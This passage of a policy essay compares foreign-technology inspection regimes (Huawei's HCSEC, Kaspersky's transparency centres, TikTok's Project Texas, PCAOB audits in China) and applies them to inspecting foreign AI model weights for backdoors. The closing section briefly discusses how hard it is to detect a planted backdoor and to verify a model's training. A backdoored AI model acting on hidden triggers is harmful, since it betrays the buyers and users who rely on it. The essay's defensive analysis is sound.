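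In July, ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered all Huawei equipment removed from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* gives the sanctions as the reason. Ministers did not order the equipment's removal from all older networks, because the NCSC had advised that the disruption would be more dangerous than keeping it. On 1 November 2020, Huawei and the NCSC moved HCSEC into a separate company that was not under sanctions, which solved the first problem but not the second. Ministers later made the 2027 deadline legally binding, as the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* records.

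### Kaspersky's move to Switzerland

In September 2017 the US government told its civilian agencies to stop using Kaspersky's software. The company launched its Global Transparency Initiative the following month. In 2018 it opened a centre in Zurich where governments and business customers could examine its source code and updates, and it later opened others. It also began moving customers' data to Swiss servers and hired a large accountancy firm to audit how it produced and released its antivirus updates. Kaspersky had to keep paying for the servers and audits, and it exposed valuable code to outsiders.

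The US Commerce Department banned the software anyway in June 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) gives three reasons:

- Kaspersky was subject to Russian law and had to comply with requests from the Russian security service, which the company did not dispute.
- Its software could collect sensitive data from American computers and make it available to Russia.
- Its deep access to those computers could allow someone to install malicious software, or to withhold the updates that protect particular customers.

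All three concern what Russia could make Kaspersky do. The bureau wrote that the risk depended on whether someone could use the software strategically against the United States, not on how well it caught viruses. It even cited the Swiss servers as one of the foreign interests that brought Kaspersky's sales under its rules.

Kaspersky offered to change its American operations and staffing and to add further technical safeguards. The bureau rejected all the proposals as insufficient, saying that employees in Russia would still have access to the systems, that the company's leaders could change its data policies at will, and that its engineers could design weaknesses into the code. The ban exempted Kaspersky's training courses and threat reports, which give customers information without running on their machines. Kaspersky began closing its American business on 20 July, according to International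 Trade Insights.

### Project Texas and the sale of TikTok

TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, tried to reassure Washington with a plan called Project Texas. In July 2022 TikTok created a subsidiary, US Data Security, to control American users' data and decide which content to remove. According to Lawfare, TikTok would nominate the subsidiary's independent board, subject to review by the US government committee that examines foreign investments. The board would answer to that committee instead of ByteDance. Lawfare adds that the subsidiary would employ US-based staff and store the data on Oracle's servers, and that Oracle would inspect the source code. TikTok also offered the government the power to shut the app down if the company broke the agreement.

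TikTok spent about $1.5 billion on Project Texas, according to The Daily Upside's *TikTok’s US Data Safeguards Are a $1.5 Billion Money Pit*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Bloomberg Government's *Oracle’s Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) puts the spending by TikTok and Oracle in the billions. The Verge cites reports that employees in China could still see American users' data and that the changes were "largely cosmetic". The Internet Governance Project, by contrast, called Project Texas "security theater" because it thought there was no threat to address.

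The Biden administration rejected the plan. In court, US officials said that TikTok's source code had about two billion lines and that Oracle expected to need three years to review it. TikTok's programmers would keep changing the code during that time. In April 2024, Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban. An appeals court upheld the law that December and accepted the government's judgement that only a sale would be enough.

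President Trump then delayed enforcement five times. In January 2026 a joint venture took over the American business. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15%, while ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just below the 20% at which the law would count the venture as foreign-controlled. The Center for American Progress' *The TikTok Deal Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* reports that the deal valued the business at $14 billion, far below analysts' estimates.

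Oracle still stores the data and checks the code, and the main difference from the rejected plan is who owns the business. Jim Secreto, a former official who worked on the Biden administration's policy, called the plan "Project Texas 2.0" in Magzter's *Trump Revives Project Texas for Tik Tok*. In *Letter to Oracle on TikTok USDS*, Senator Markey questioned whether reviewing source code could reveal manipulation of the app's recommendations, especially if China hid malicious code in an urgent security patch.

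### Three explanations for the refusals

One possible explanation is that the signals contained too little information. That fits TikTok, whose code was too large and changed too often to review, and whose safeguards reportedly let data through. It also fits Kaspersky, since visitors to a transparency centre could examine the code as it stood that day, but customers' computers would keep receiving new updates. But HCSEC gave Britain a great deal of information about Huawei, much of it damaging. The inspectors found no sign of sabotage. They did give Britain good reason to think Huawei was careless, and therefore dangerous to rely on even if it was honest, because a hostile state can exploit an accidental flaw as well as a planted one.

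Another explanation is that inspection shows how a company behaves now, while governments feared what it might be forced to do later. The Kaspersky decision fits this explanation best, because the bureau's objections would have applied even if every review had found the code clean. Britain shared this fear but did not treat it as decisive. In January 2020 the NCSC knew that Beijing could compel Huawei to act against Britain, and it still accepted Huawei equipment in up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of a 5G network. Over the next six months, the new sanctions changed whether inspectors could assess future equipment, while Chinese law stayed the same.

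Governments may also have had motives that evidence about the product could not address. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, attributes Britain's ban to pressure from Washington and from many members of the governing Conservative Party. The timing of the ban doesn't show whether political pressure or security concerns led to it, because the US sanctions made inspection harder and also showed how determined Washington was. In TikTok's case, one US president rejected Oracle's supervision as inadequate and the next accepted it as part of a sale. No new evidence about the code explains that change, although the new owners had less reason to obey Beijing.

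Experiments suggest that a signal can fail even without such motives. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) tested sunk costs, which are paid at the outset. Senders paid them much as the theory predicts, but receivers did not respond as the senders expected. Huawei's $2 billion pledge met a similar response from the NCSC, which wanted to see better code. Quek later noted that research on costly signals has produced mixed results, and that policymakers rarely explain their signals in terms of sunk costs.

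People can also make the opposite mistake. In an experiment reported in *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024), recipients trusted a promise more often when it had taken more effort to send, although the people who sent such promises were no more trustworthy. When Bradley asked them directly, the recipients did not expect higher-effort promises to be more reliable. Governments have teams of analysts and may judge signals differently from participants in an experiment, but both studies suggest that a developer should find out what would convince a buyer before spending money on it.

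### The inspections that kept Chinese companies on American exchanges

American regulators have accepted one inspection arrangement with China. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. For years it could not fully inspect auditors in China, where officials cited state-secrets laws, according to DLA Piper (2022). Under a 2020 law, companies would lose access to American exchanges if the PCAOB could not inspect their auditors for three consecutive years. Prentice, Xie and Heavey (2022) reported in *US PCAOB says is able to inspect firms in China* that about 200 Chinese companies were at risk.

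PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists the board's three conditions for full access. The board had to be able to choose which firms and audits to examine without consulting Chinese officials, see complete records and keep what it needed, and question anyone involved. In August 2022, China agreed to procedures for meeting these conditions. The board then sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks. They examined eight audits by two firms, deliberately choosing kinds that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. Chinese officials handed over everything without redactions, and in December the board withdrew its finding that China was obstructing it.

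The inspectors had found numerous potential deficiencies in the audits, about as many as in first inspections elsewhere. China kept the agreement anyway, because the law required only that the board have full access. Huawei, by contrast, lost credibility when its inspectors did their job well and found flaws.

The table compares what the authorities wanted in each case with what the company could provide.

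| Case | What the authorities wanted | Could the company provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei in Britain | Better engineering, and equipment that inspectors could assess | The first, yes; the second became much harder after the US sanctions |
| Kaspersky in the United States | No Russian control over the software | Only by cutting the American business off from Russia |
| TikTok in the United States | An end to ByteDance's control | Only by selling, which Chinese export rules also restricted |
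| Chinese companies on US exchanges | Full access to their auditors | Only with Beijing's agreement, which it gave |

The accounting agreement also addressed a simpler fear. Inspectors wanted to know whether auditors had done their work properly, and the records of that work already existed. A bad audit can cost investors a lot of money, but it does not give a foreign state access to a phone network. The agreement did not keep every company listed in New York. In August 2022 five large state-owned Chinese companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited low trading volumes and the cost of staying, but their departure also removed some of the most sensitive cases.

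China has to keep granting access, because the PCAOB can reverse its decision at any time. In October 2026 its chairman spent four days in China observing inspections, while Washington was stepping up scrutiny of the agreement, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that cooperation still depends on continued full access.

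### What applies to model weights

Some objections to Kaspersky and TikTok do not apply to a model that a buyer runs on its own machines, because downloaded weights do not change or send data back to the developer. Network equipment, by contrast, stays in service for years and needs regular updates from its maker, and a government could order the maker to sabotage any update.

A foreign AI model should also be easier to remove than Huawei's equipment if trusting it proves to be a mistake. Britain gave phone companies more than seven years to remove Huawei from their 5G networks, whereas the House Homeland Security Committee estimates that replacing a model built into other products can take months, though a backdoor could still do serious damage in that time.

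Inspectors of open weights would have one large advantage over HCSEC, because everyone who downloads a release gets the same file and can check its fingerprint to confirm this. A review in Sweden could therefore help a buyer in Britain. HCSEC could not rely on foreign reviews of Huawei's equipment, because it had no proof that other countries used the same software.

Inspecting an AI model would be harder in other ways. Nobody can read weights the way HCSEC's staff could read source code and recognise a default password. The AI equivalent of matching source code to a binary is proving that the declared data and training code produced the weights. Huawei needed about seven years to match source code to a binary for one product, even though building software takes far less computing than training a large model.

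Careful inspectors will also find ordinary flaws. Huawei's experience suggests that a developer should fix as many as it can before the inspection, and agree with buyers on how to treat the rest. The NCSC's distinction between bad engineering and state interference would be useful for this, since a model can write insecure code without anyone intending it.

Outside governments can also interrupt inspections. American sanctions threatened to stop Huawei from sending designs to British inspectors, partly because Huawei owned the inspection centre. A Chinese AI developer could reduce this risk by having an independent company run the centre from the start, but it might still need the Chinese government's permission to send training records abroad.

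The PCAOB's three conditions would work well for an audit of training. The auditor would choose which runs, datasets and checkpoints to examine, see complete records and keep copies, and question any employee. If a regulator published such conditions in advance and promised market access to developers that met them, they would know what they would gain by agreeing to an audit. The regulator would have less leverage than the PCAOB, because a developer excluded from a market can still give its weights away there. The threat of exclusion would matter most to companies that earn money from foreign customers, and least to a saboteur that only wants its model to be used.
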